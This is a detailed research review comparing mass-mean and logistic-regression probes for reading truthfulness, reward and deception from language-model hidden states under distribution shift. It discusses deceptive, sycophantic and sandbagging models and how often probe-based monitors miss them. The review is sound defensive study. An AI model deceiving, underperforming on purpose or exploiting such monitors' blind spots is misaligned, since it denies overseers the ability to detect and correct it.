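The paper's summary suggests that this happened to some extent. It also gives separate averages for extreme and probing shifts, which are 7% and 9% for LoRA. Both are higher than LoRA's 4% average on the benchmark, so they must cover more than the 15 chosen shifts, and presumably cover all 69. Mass-mean averages 7% on the extreme shifts, the same as LoRA, and 14% on the probing ones. Harder questions and new topics count as extreme shifts, so the wider set shows no advantage for mass-mean there.

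The score also depends on how one builds the mean difference. Clymer and colleagues tested Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which in their version is a difference of means over hidden states from 16 layers instead of 48 attention heads. It scored 9% with the same prompt as mass-mean, and 4%, the same as LoRA, with a prompt asking the model to consider how far the responder follows the instruction. Changing the prompt lowered the score by five points, more than half of mass-mean's lead over LoRA.

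They also tried a mean difference built from contrast pairs. They asked the model whether the responder had followed the instruction, added "Yes" or "No", and subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes". They did this for the good and the bad response, took the difference between the two results, and averaged these differences. This was meant to cancel features such as helpfulness and length and leave only the truth of the answer. The method scored 9% overall, again below plain mass-mean. On the sycophancy target its accuracy was 29%, while the first version of LAT reached 91%. All three methods subtract averages, but on that target they differ by more than mass-mean differs from LoRA.

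An average score of 4% on the benchmark can mean little. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a fourth method, looks for a direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. It averaged 4%, the same as LoRA, even though it was right only 53% of the time without a shift. Random guessing scores at least 0.36 on three of the 15 shifts, so a near-random method gets much of its total from those three.

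### Would logistic regression also have beaten LoRA?

Neither mass-mean nor logistic-regression probes change the model's hidden states. If LoRA transfers badly because training distorts those states, logistic regression should avoid this problem too.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such distortion matters. Le, Cao and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data used to train a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment with two Qwen models. They trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

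The large models often beat their teachers by more on the source dataset than on other datasets. In one Qwen experiment, a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset.

Le and colleagues then added a penalty on how far fine-tuning moves the hidden states:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance from the original hidden states).

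They call this anchoring. With UltraFeedback as the source, it raised the gain over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. It did not always help. A Qwen model trained with anchoring on another helpfulness dataset was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

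As λ approaches infinity, the final hidden states become fixed, so the reward model becomes a logistic-regression probe fitted to paired differences. Anchored fine-tuning therefore lies between ordinary fine-tuning and logistic regression, and its better transfer suggests that a logistic probe might have beaten LoRA on GENIES too. But transfer may be best at a moderate λ and worse once the states are frozen.

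Frozen states do not guarantee good transfer either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) fitted linear reward heads to frozen hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested all four heads on UltraFeedback. Since the states are frozen and the loss is Bradley-Terry, these heads are logistic-regression probes. The heads trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated good from bad responses by fairly wide margins but did worse on UltraFeedback than the head trained on SHP, a set of ranked Reddit replies. The paper attributes this to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF having too few of the kinds of comparison that matter in UltraFeedback. A mass-mean probe fitted to the same data would also have too few of these comparisons.

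### Logistic regression against an unlabelled direction

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test on preference data in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They showed a model two texts followed by a sentence stating that Choice 1 was better, then did the same with Choice 2. The difference between the two final hidden states, after subtracting the average for each ending, should mostly reflect the model's own preference between the choices. They read this difference using either logistic regression on human labels or principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels and takes the direction along which the differences vary most.

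When source and target matched, logistic regression usually did better than PCA. It also did better than fine-tuning Gemma 2 models on the same number of examples, whether with LoRA or by training all the weights. So mass-mean is not the only probe that beats fine-tuning, at least without a distribution shift.

PCA usually did better than logistic regression after a shift. Maiya and colleagues built probes on each of six datasets using Llama 3.1 70B and tested each probe on the other five. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. PCA scored higher in 22 of the 30 combinations and logistic regression in five, with three ties. The table shows the average F1 over the five targets for each source. The first three datasets are about the quality of summaries or stories, and the other three are about common sense.

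| Source | Logistic regression | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| HANNA | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| CaTeRS | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| ROCStories | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MCTACO | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Logistic regression transferred as well as PCA when trained on ROCStories or MCTACO, but scored 9 to 18 points lower when trained on any of the other four datasets. PCA also predicts the labels of ROCStories and MCTACO best, with an F1 of at least 0.95 from every source, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 on the other four. This suggests that logistic regression finds a direction for the model's own judgment when the labels nearly always match it, but if they often differ, it also fits whatever predicts the differences in that dataset, which may be useless or harmful on other datasets.

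It is tempting to read this as a win for mass-mean, because PCA is also a simple method that does not fit a classifier. The two are related. Suppose the model's judgment shifts each difference by m or −m, and everything else adds noise with covariance N. The differences then have covariance

mmᵀ + N.

If N is equal in every direction, PCA finds m because it is the direction of greatest variation. Mass-mean also finds m if the labels match the model's judgment, so the two methods would transfer equally well. But mass-mean uses the same labels as logistic regression. If those labels depend partly on features specific to one dataset, the mean difference will include those features, while the PCA direction may not. Mass-mean's results could therefore fall anywhere between the two columns of the table.

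### Mass-mean against logistic regression without a shift

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the two probes on the same examples, but not under distribution shift. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they built a direction from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. A logistic-regression probe fitted to the same 200 question-and-answer states scored within 2.1 percentage points of this mean-difference direction in every model, both on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA.

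They conclude that the mean difference captures everything that 50 examples can provide. This conclusion is broader than their result, which covers only accuracy on the source data. They reported transfer only for the mean difference. The table shows how a direction built on ARC-Challenge changed accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points relative to the zero-shot choice.

| Target | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
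|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Sentence completion | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The direction usually helped on other factual subjects and hurt on sentence completion. On TruthfulQA, it helped much less than a direction built on TruthfulQA itself, which gained 38 to 45 points in these three models. These gains are best treated as provisional because the paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more sceptical conclusion.

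Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to low cosine similarity between directions built on different tasks. But low similarity does not always prevent transfer. In the Qwen model, the directions for ARC-Challenge and biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC-Challenge direction gained 20 points on biology. The logistic directions that Maiya and colleagues fitted to different datasets mostly had cosines near zero, but the one from MCTACO reached an F1 of 0.99 on ROCStories.

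Two probes' scores can be correlated even when their directions are perpendicular, because the covariance between the scores w·h and v·h is wᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. With the within-class covariance from the earlier two-dimensional example, the scores along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.88. Comparing scores on target data is therefore a better way to tell whether two probes make the same judgments than comparing their directions.

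### Ranking a model's own answers

People often want a judge to pick the best of a model's many answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a close relative of mass-mean on this task in *CLUE*. They recorded how the hidden states at every layer changed between the start and end of a model's reasoning, then averaged these changes separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions. They classified each new solution by which average its own change was closer to.

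For a single layer and ordinary distance, this is a mass-mean probe with a built-in threshold. A state h is closer to the good average when

(μ₊ − μ₋)·h > ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²).

The match is only approximate for CLUE, which averages distances over all layers. It is even looser for ranking, where CLUE uses only the distance to the average of the correct solutions.

Liang and colleagues tested the transfer from mathematics to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question they generated 64 answers, kept the 16 that CLUE ranked highest, and took a majority vote among them. The table compares this with a vote among all 64 and with the single answer CLUE ranked highest.

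| Model | Average answer | Vote among all 64 | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | CLUE's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 46.5% |
| Polaris 4B | 55.2% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 54.9% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 56.6% |

The gains were small, and for Polaris the top choice was less accurate than an answer picked at random. On competition mathematics, which is close to the source data, filtering raised the accuracy of the Nemotron model's vote from 56.7% to 70.0%. The baselines were voting, a confidence-based method and GPT-4o as a judge, and did not include a logistic-regression probe.

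Armstrong and colleagues' mean-difference direction from ARC-Challenge did not transfer to choosing among five model-written answers to each trivia question. Accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote sentences of varying length.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) also averages the activations of selected attention heads, but it uses the averages to steer the model while the model judges a response, and takes the score from the model's output probabilities. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how well mass-mean works as a probe.

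### What a direct test would need

A fair test on preference data would fit both probes to the same hidden states, try several penalties for logistic regression, and choose among them without using target data. It would also need many pairs. When Kirin compared the two ways of fitting a logistic probe, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy was about two points wide even with 8,000 pairs. With 500 pairs it would be about eight points wide, too wide to detect a gap as small as the 2.1 points in Armstrong and colleagues' comparison.

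Small mistakes in preparing the data can matter more than the choice of probe. An earlier version of Kirin's study cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the final replies, the only part where the two conversations in a pair differ. This made 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical and lowered the probe's measured accuracy by four to five points. If a target dataset has longer conversations than the source, the same mistake would look like a failure to transfer.

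## Which probe carries over from easy questions to hard ones, and from a truthful speaker to an untruthful one?

In the closest controlled comparison of the two probes, mass-mean carried over better from easy questions to hard ones, while logistic regression carried over better from contexts where the model answers truthfully to contexts where it does not. The two tied when difficulty and truthfulness changed together. Most of the gaps were small, and which probe led depended on the fine-tuning and the prompt format. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not confirmed the easy-to-hard result, mainly because most of it tests only one of the two probes.

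### Alice, Bob and the choice of layer

The comparison uses the Alice and Bob models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned on 12 datasets and call "quirky". The models imitate a system that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one in Bob's contexts. A probe fitted in Alice's contexts has to identify the correct answer in Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty, and called the bottom quarter easy and the top quarter hard. This allows three kinds of transfer:

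- **Easy to hard.** The source has easy questions and the target has hard ones.
- **Alice to Bob.** The source has Alice's contexts and the target has Bob's.
- **Both at once.** The source has easy questions in Alice's contexts and the target has hard questions in Bob's.

The third is closest to the practical problem. People can check a model's answers to easy questions, and they want to be able to tell whether its answers to hard ones are right, even if the model has stopped being truthful.

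Moving from Alice to Bob is difficult because the truth and what the model is about to say coincide in Alice's contexts. Suppose one number in the hidden state reflects whether a proposed answer is correct, and a second reflects whether the model is about to endorse it. In Alice's contexts, let the two numbers average (1, 2) for correct answers and (−1, −2) for incorrect ones, and vary independently within each class with variances of 1 and 4. The mass-mean direction is then (1, 2), and by Theorem F.1 the logistic direction is (1, 0.5).

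When Bob rejects a correct answer, the model's average state is (1, −2), and when he endorses an incorrect one, it is (−1, 2). Mass-mean scores these −3 and 3, so it ranks them backwards. Logistic regression scores both 0, which is no better than chance but less harmful than ranking them backwards. But if the second number had a variance of only 0.25, the logistic direction would be (1, 8), and it would rank the answers backwards even more reliably than mass-mean. Either probe can therefore do better on this shift, depending on how cleanly the model represents the answer it is about to give.

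Choosing the right layer can reduce the problem. Mallen and colleagues found that probes usually track the model's knowledge independently of its output, especially in the middle layers. They therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on source data as at the best layer. This rule needs no labels from the target, and it avoids the later layers, where the answer the model is about to give is more likely to dominate. Armstrong and colleagues, whose models had not learned to give wrong answers on cue, instead chose the layer with the highest accuracy on held-out source questions. In their five models, that layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through the network.

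Probes at early layers can also fail to carry over. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted logistic probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. With the simple statements as the source, the rule of taking the earliest good layer would choose a layer at or near layer 4, where the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

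Choosing an early layer is riskier still for hard questions. In the same model, the truth of arithmetic statements, and of statements that require counting several cities, became readable only in much later layers than the truth of simple facts. A layer chosen on easy facts may come before the model has computed the answer to a hard question. In that case, no linear probe could read the answer at that layer, whether its weights came from averaging or from optimisation.

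### What the quirky models showed

The table gives each probe's performance gap recovered (PGR). A contrast pair here is two copies of a question with opposite answers attached, and the probe takes both as input.

| Transfer | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Easy Alice to hard Bob | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Easy Alice to hard Bob, contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.72 |

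Mallen and colleagues report that mass-mean generalises better when only the difficulty changes from easy to hard, but they plot the result without listing the values. The first two rows of the table give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Restricting the source to easy questions and the target to hard ones lowered logistic regression's score by 0.13 and mass-mean's by 0.07. This difference was enough to cancel the lead logistic regression had when only the speaker changed.

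Part of this extra drop in performance may come from having less training data rather than from difficulty. Unless the researchers equalised the numbers, the probes trained on the easy quarter of a dataset had only a quarter of the examples, and less data tends to hurt logistic regression more than mass-mean. A cleaner test would compare a probe trained on easy questions with one trained on the same number of questions drawn from all difficulties.

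Contrast pairs helped both probes, but logistic regression more (0.07 against 0.03). Reading both copies in a pair cancels what the question contributes to each, which matters for AUROC because it compares answers to different questions. Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best probing method overall, with a PGR of 0.89 from Alice to Bob. So although mass-mean did better on harder questions, logistic regression is the better choice for the combined shift, based on these experiments, if contrast pairs are available.

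Two changes of setup moved the results by more than the gaps in the table. Mallen and colleagues normally fine-tuned their models with LoRA.

| Setup | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned models | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B with standardised prompt templates | 0.57 | 0.78 |

With full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, logistic regression led by 0.06. With standardised templates on Mistral 7B, mass-mean led by 0.21, the largest gap in any of these comparisons. The second result comes from a single base model, so it might be particular to Mistral. Still, both the way a model learned to give wrong answers and the format of its prompts affected which probe transferred better, though neither has any obvious connection to question difficulty. This makes it hard to treat the tie in the main results as a general property of the two methods.

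### Averages and unusable scores

An average over 12 datasets can hide large differences between them. If logistic regression led by 0.60 on one dataset and tied on the other 11, its average lead would be 0.05, which is its actual average lead in transfer from Alice to Bob. A tie on average could come from 12 near-ties or from each probe winning by a lot on different datasets. The advice would differ, because in the second case a practitioner would gain a lot by finding out which kind of dataset they had.

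PGR is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close, which makes this worse. At the average gap of 0.34, an error of 0.02 in a probe's AUROC changes its PGR by about 0.06. On the questions about capital cities, the same error changes it by 0.5, so a PGR from that dataset mostly reflects noise. If the floor were above the ceiling, PGR would be meaningless, since a more accurate probe would get a lower score.

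The order of averaging can change which probe ranks higher. In the table, the floor and ceiling for capital cities are real, and all other numbers are invented.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Logistic AUROC | Mass-mean AUROC | Logistic PGR | Mass-mean PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dataset | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Capital cities | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
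| Average of the two PGRs | | | | | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PGR of the average AUROCs | 0.695 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Averaging the two PGRs puts mass-mean well ahead, because a 0.02 difference in AUROC on capital cities changes PGR far more than a 0.04 difference on the other dataset. Averaging the AUROCs first puts logistic regression ahead. Comparing raw AUROCs on each dataset avoids this dependence on the averaging method. From Alice to Bob, logistic regression leads by 0.05 in PGR, which is less than 0.02 in AUROC at the average gap of 0.34.

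### Harder questions in later studies

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both probes on a related shift. The team trained logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes) and a small neural network on simple factual statements. They then tested all four on statements joined by "and" or "or", multiple-choice exam questions, and trivia questions that the model had answered itself.

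In Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low threshold. Transfer was weaker for "or" than for "and" on three of the topics, so the type of statement seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of probe.

Bao and colleagues' clearest comparison of the probes used negated statements in eight Llama models. Every probe failed on all six topics in the two weakest models and succeeded on all six in the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between the probes were negligible. They conclude that in more capable models, transfer depends more on the model than on the probe.

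This doesn't contradict the advantage that Mallen and colleagues found for mass-mean on harder questions, because negating a sentence is different from asking a harder question. But it suggests the advantage might shrink in stronger models than the ones they used. In GENIES, mass-mean did slightly worse than LoRA on both easy-to-hard shifts, so those results don't support a special advantage on difficulty either.

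Poulis and colleagues isolated difficulty better than earlier tests did by counting the steps needed to check a statement. Their easiest factual statements require one fact, while the hardest are true only if exactly two of six cities are in Germany and one is in Greece. Their arithmetic statements have one, two or three operations. Transfer got significantly worse after only a few extra steps. They note that earlier tests, such as the move from simple statements to exam questions, left the cause of weak transfer unclear because exam questions also cover new subjects and can be ambiguous. All their probes were logistic, so their results show that added difficulty weakens transfer, but not whether mass-mean probes would be less affected.

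Their work also shows that the prompt affects transfer. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the probes' directions substantially and could improve transfer between factual tasks. Templates also had a large effect in the quirky models. A comparison of two probes under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a much larger shift. They trained a logistic probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. To make the task more realistic, they chose one solution at random and gave it a conspicuous but irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation, a change of tense or a character who agrees with it.

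None of the tested methods, including this probe and several that use no labels, performed reliably. Performance fell most when the added feature was the most salient to the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but most methods detected the statements' political leaning instead.

A mass-mean probe would have had the same problem. The number comparisons contained no exclamation marks or agreeable characters, so neither probe could have learned from them to ignore these features. Logistic regression can tilt away from a nuisance feature only if the feature varies in the source data. If the feature first appears in the target data, any difference between the probes depends on how each probe's direction happens to align with it.

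The meaning of "hard" also varies between studies. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* criticises earlier work for splitting data coarsely into easy and hard, and estimates difficulty only from models' performance on each question. The quirky models' quarters are also a coarse split. Comparing only the easiest and hardest quarters shows whether a probe loses accuracy over a large jump in difficulty, but not whether the loss is gradual or whether mass-mean's advantage appears only on very hard questions.

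### Other untruthful speakers

Bob is an unusually simple untruthful speaker, because a single name triggers his errors and they follow a fixed pattern. Two studies from 2026 used more varied untruthful speakers.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared how well both probes tell honest responses from deceptive ones. Unlike in Mallen and colleagues' task, the probe has to detect the deception itself, not the correct answer behind it. The source data contained identical answers that were honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. The study built probes from the last token alone and from the average over tokens.

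On data like the source, the last-token logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and the last-token mass-mean probe had 0.948. On two new datasets pooled together, the mass-mean probe did better, with 0.696 against 0.571 for the logistic probe. Averaging over tokens raised the logistic probe's AUROC to 0.722, the highest of any probe on the new datasets. The study used one strong L2 penalty throughout, so a different penalty might change these rankings.

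The pooled scores also combine two very different targets. In AI Liar, as in the source data, the system prompt determines whether an answer is deceptive. Every probe except last-token logistic regression scored above 0.95 there, and mass-mean averaged over tokens scored highest at 0.992. In Roleplaying, deception depends on what the answer says, and the best score was 0.706, from logistic regression averaged over tokens. Mass-mean therefore led on the target that resembled the source but not on the more distant shift, where it would be expected to lead if it were generally the more robust method.

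The Roleplaying score may depend heavily on the language model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built a logistic-regression probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and the probe scored 0.964 on the same dataset. The study's suggested explanation is model size, though Apollo's probe may have differed in other ways too.

Probes do not always transfer, even on a large model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also used Llama-3.3-70B, and trained linear probes on five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. The probes transferred well between the five types and to some earlier honesty benchmarks. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies was nearly perfect on data of the same kind, but had an AUROC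 of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance.

Probes transferred substantially better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. The directions for sycophancy and the types of truth were also more similar in base models. The paper concludes that chat training moves sycophancy into a more separate part of the hidden state. A probe can therefore fail on a new kind of lie because of how developers trained the model, and computing the probe's weights differently from the same source data may not fix it.

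## Which probe carries over when the topic or the wording changes?

Neither probe consistently transfers better when the topic or wording changes. On new examples like those in the training data, logistic regression usually beats mass-mean by a few points of AUROC. After a shift, that lead tends to shrink or disappear, and in some settings mass-mean does better. Which probe does better also depends on model size and on which token's hidden state the probe reads. These tests use true statements, correct answers and particular behaviours instead of human preferences, so they are indirect evidence about reward transfer.

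### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark's datasets each contain short true and false statements of one type. The table gives examples of the shifts they tested.

| Source | Target | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" | "The city of Zagreb is not in Japan" | Wording |
| "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" | "Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four" | Wording |
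| Statements about one city | Two such statements joined by "and" or "or" | Wording |
| Statements about cities | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" | Topic and wording |
| Comparisons of numbers | Varied claims about companies | Topic and wording |

Each topic has its own sentence pattern, so none of these tests changes the topic alone.

Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the full stop that ends each statement, centred the data, and gave neither probe an intercept. Centring a target dataset on its own average removes anything that the topic adds to every hidden state, so a threshold of zero can still work. Centring requires no labels, but it requires roughly equal numbers of true and false statements. Suppose true statements score 1 on average, false ones score −1, and 80% of the statements are true. The overall average is then 0.6, so centring moves the two class averages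 to 0.4 and −1.6, and a threshold of zero would mislabel many true statements.

Whichever method was used, probes built only on comparisons of numbers were at least 92% accurate on Spanish translations. But probes built on statements about cities did poorly on negated statements about cities, and those built on "larger than" comparisons did poorly on "smaller than" ones. A small change of wording that reverses the meaning can therefore hurt transfer more than a new topic. Adding the opposite statements to the source data improved transfer.

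The paper's conclusion about the two probes changed between versions. The abstract of the first version, from 2023, said that mass-mean "generalizes better" than other probes, although the results section, which covered LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, reported only that it did slightly better on average. The later version covers three sizes of LLaMA-2. Mass-mean was less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model and about equal to it on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The main change is the lower accuracy on the smallest model, since a slight lead and a tie are not very different. The later version no longer supports the claim that mass-mean transfers better.

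The tie on larger models agrees with Bao and colleagues, who found that the choice of probe barely affected transfer to negated statements in Llama-2-13B-Chat and larger models.

A mass-mean probe also performed best in a much broader search on Llama-2-13b-chat, which combined eight methods, 18 source datasets and 10 layers to give about 1,400 probes. The datasets ranged from news categories and product reviews to factual statements, so the topic, the wording and often the task itself changed. The best probe came from layer 21 and was built on a dataset about categories of encyclopedia entries. On average, it reached 92.8% of the accuracy of probes built directly on the target dataset.

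The 92.8% figure is a share of the accuracy of a probe built on the target. If that probe is 80% accurate, the transferred probe is about 74% accurate, and random guessing between two answers would recover 62.5%. The search also selected the winning probe using labelled validation examples from the same 18 datasets, which a developer with no target labels could not do. Other methods, sources and layers did nearly as well, so one mass-mean probe ranking first is little evidence that the method beats logistic regression.

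### Results without a shift

Marks and Tegmark used the covariance-corrected version of mass-mean on held-out statements from the source dataset and the plain version everywhere else. Their results without a shift are therefore not a fair baseline for measuring how much the plain version's performance drops under a shift.

In other studies, logistic regression is usually more accurate before the topic or wording changes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used probes to predict whose instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 92% at its best layer, layer 20, and mass-mean reached 81% at its best layer, layer 14.

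The gaps are smaller on other tasks. On medical questions in their original style, the average AUROC over four models was 0.776 for logistic regression and 0.754 for mass-mean. On sycophancy, the two were nearly equal, at 0.975 and 0.976, when applied to the last token. Theorem F.1 predicts logistic regression's usual advantage on the source distribution but gives no guarantee for other distributions.

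### The same medical questions in different words

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tests the effect of changing only the wording. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. They built both probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

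Averaged over the three new styles, both probes ended at an AUROC of about 0.68. Logistic regression fell by 0.095 and mass-mean by 0.075, but mass-mean had started about 0.02 lower. The AUROC after the shift is a better basis for choosing a probe than the size of the fall, because a probe that starts at chance would show little or no fall.

The probes tie overall, but there are large differences between styles and between tokens. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models, with the probes applied at either the last token of the question or the first token of the answer.

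| Style | Logistic, question token | Mass-mean, question token | Logistic, answer token | Mass-mean, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (source) | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |

These figures for the new styles cover the 100 held-out questions as well as rewritten versions of questions the probes were trained on in textbook form. They therefore measure the effect of wording when some of the facts were already in the training data.

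With the question token, logistic regression was slightly better on patient and casual language, while mass-mean was clearly better on clinical shorthand. On the held-out questions alone, mass-mean led on shorthand by 0.070 and was ahead in all four models. In every model, logistic regression did worse on clinical shorthand than on any other style.

With the answer token, mass-mean beat logistic regression on all three new styles, averaging 0.669 against 0.609, even though it was 0.072 behind on the original textbook prose. The source data, models and rewritten questions were the same, so changing the token was enough to turn a near-tie into a clear win for mass-mean.

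Training on more varied wording can help as much as changing the method. When the researchers trained logistic regression on an equal mix of the four styles, its AUROC on clinical shorthand rose by an average of 0.079, slightly more than mass-mean's 0.070 gain over textbook-trained logistic regression. Mixing added 0.061 across all three new styles and lowered AUROC on textbook prose by at most about 0.03. A developer who can paraphrase the source data may therefore be able to improve transfer while keeping logistic regression's advantage on the source.

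Changing the wording affects a probe's best cutoff more than its rankings. For the logistic probe on Llama-3-8B, the probability cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical shorthand and 0.04 for casual writing. The textbook cutoff would therefore work badly on casual writing, even though the probe still had an AUROC of about 0.70 there. These shifts matter less for reward transfer, which needs only rankings.

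### New topics, with and without new wording

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* includes one shift that changes the topic but keeps the format. In its sycophancy data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and asks what the assistant believes. The sycophantic reply agrees with a false belief, and the candid reply gives the truth. The source data covers city locations, Spanish translations, companies and general claims, while the target data covers arithmetic, with beliefs such as "18 − 12 = 5".

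Another shift changes both topic and wording. The source contains single messages that GPT-4o wrote to describe situations with high or low stakes, such as a dam at risk of failing or the design of a park. The target contains real conversations between people and an assistant, often over several turns.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B. "All tokens" means that the probe scores every relevant token and averages the scores.

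| Behaviour and tokens | Logistic, same kind of data | Mass-mean, same kind of data | Logistic, after the shift | Mass-mean, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, last token | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| Sycophancy, all tokens | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| High stakes, last token | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| High stakes, all tokens | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.774 | 0.737 |

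The better probe and the better choice of tokens both depended on the behaviour. For sycophancy, mass-mean led after the shift, and using the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens. Both replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the final word, so averaging dilutes the difference. For high stakes, logistic regression led and averaging worked better, probably because the evidence can appear anywhere in a conversation.

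In three of the four rows, logistic regression did worse relative to mass-mean after the shift than before it. On high stakes with the last token, its lead of 0.083 disappeared. Across these four rows and the two corresponding comparisons for deception, logistic regression's average lead is 0.034 on the same kind of data and −0.009 after the shift. Much of that change comes from deception with the last token, where logistic regression fell 0.125 behind. Without that comparison, logistic regression still leads on average after the shift, though its lead shrinks from 0.031 to 0.014.

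These gaps could be affected by the study's choice of the layer where mass-mean worked best on the source data, which slightly favours mass-mean, and by its use of a single strong penalty for logistic regression. The sycophancy scores may also partly measure agreement instead of sycophancy. In the source data, 29% of the candid replies agree with a user who is right, which should make the probes rely less on agreement, but the study did not test whether they score candid agreement differently from sycophantic agreement.

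AUROC also doesn't show how unreliable both probes would be as alarms after the shift. If a monitor can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless examples, the last-token probes each catch about 86% of sycophantic replies on the source topics. On arithmetic, mass-mean catches 20%, far more than logistic regression's 5%. On the high-stakes conversations, neither probe catches more than 6%, whether it reads the last token or averages over all tokens.

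Apollo Research compared probes on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, also changing both topic and wording. The targets included a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. According to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, while the methods performed similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones. The first task resembles monitoring everyday traffic, and the second is closer to ranking responses.

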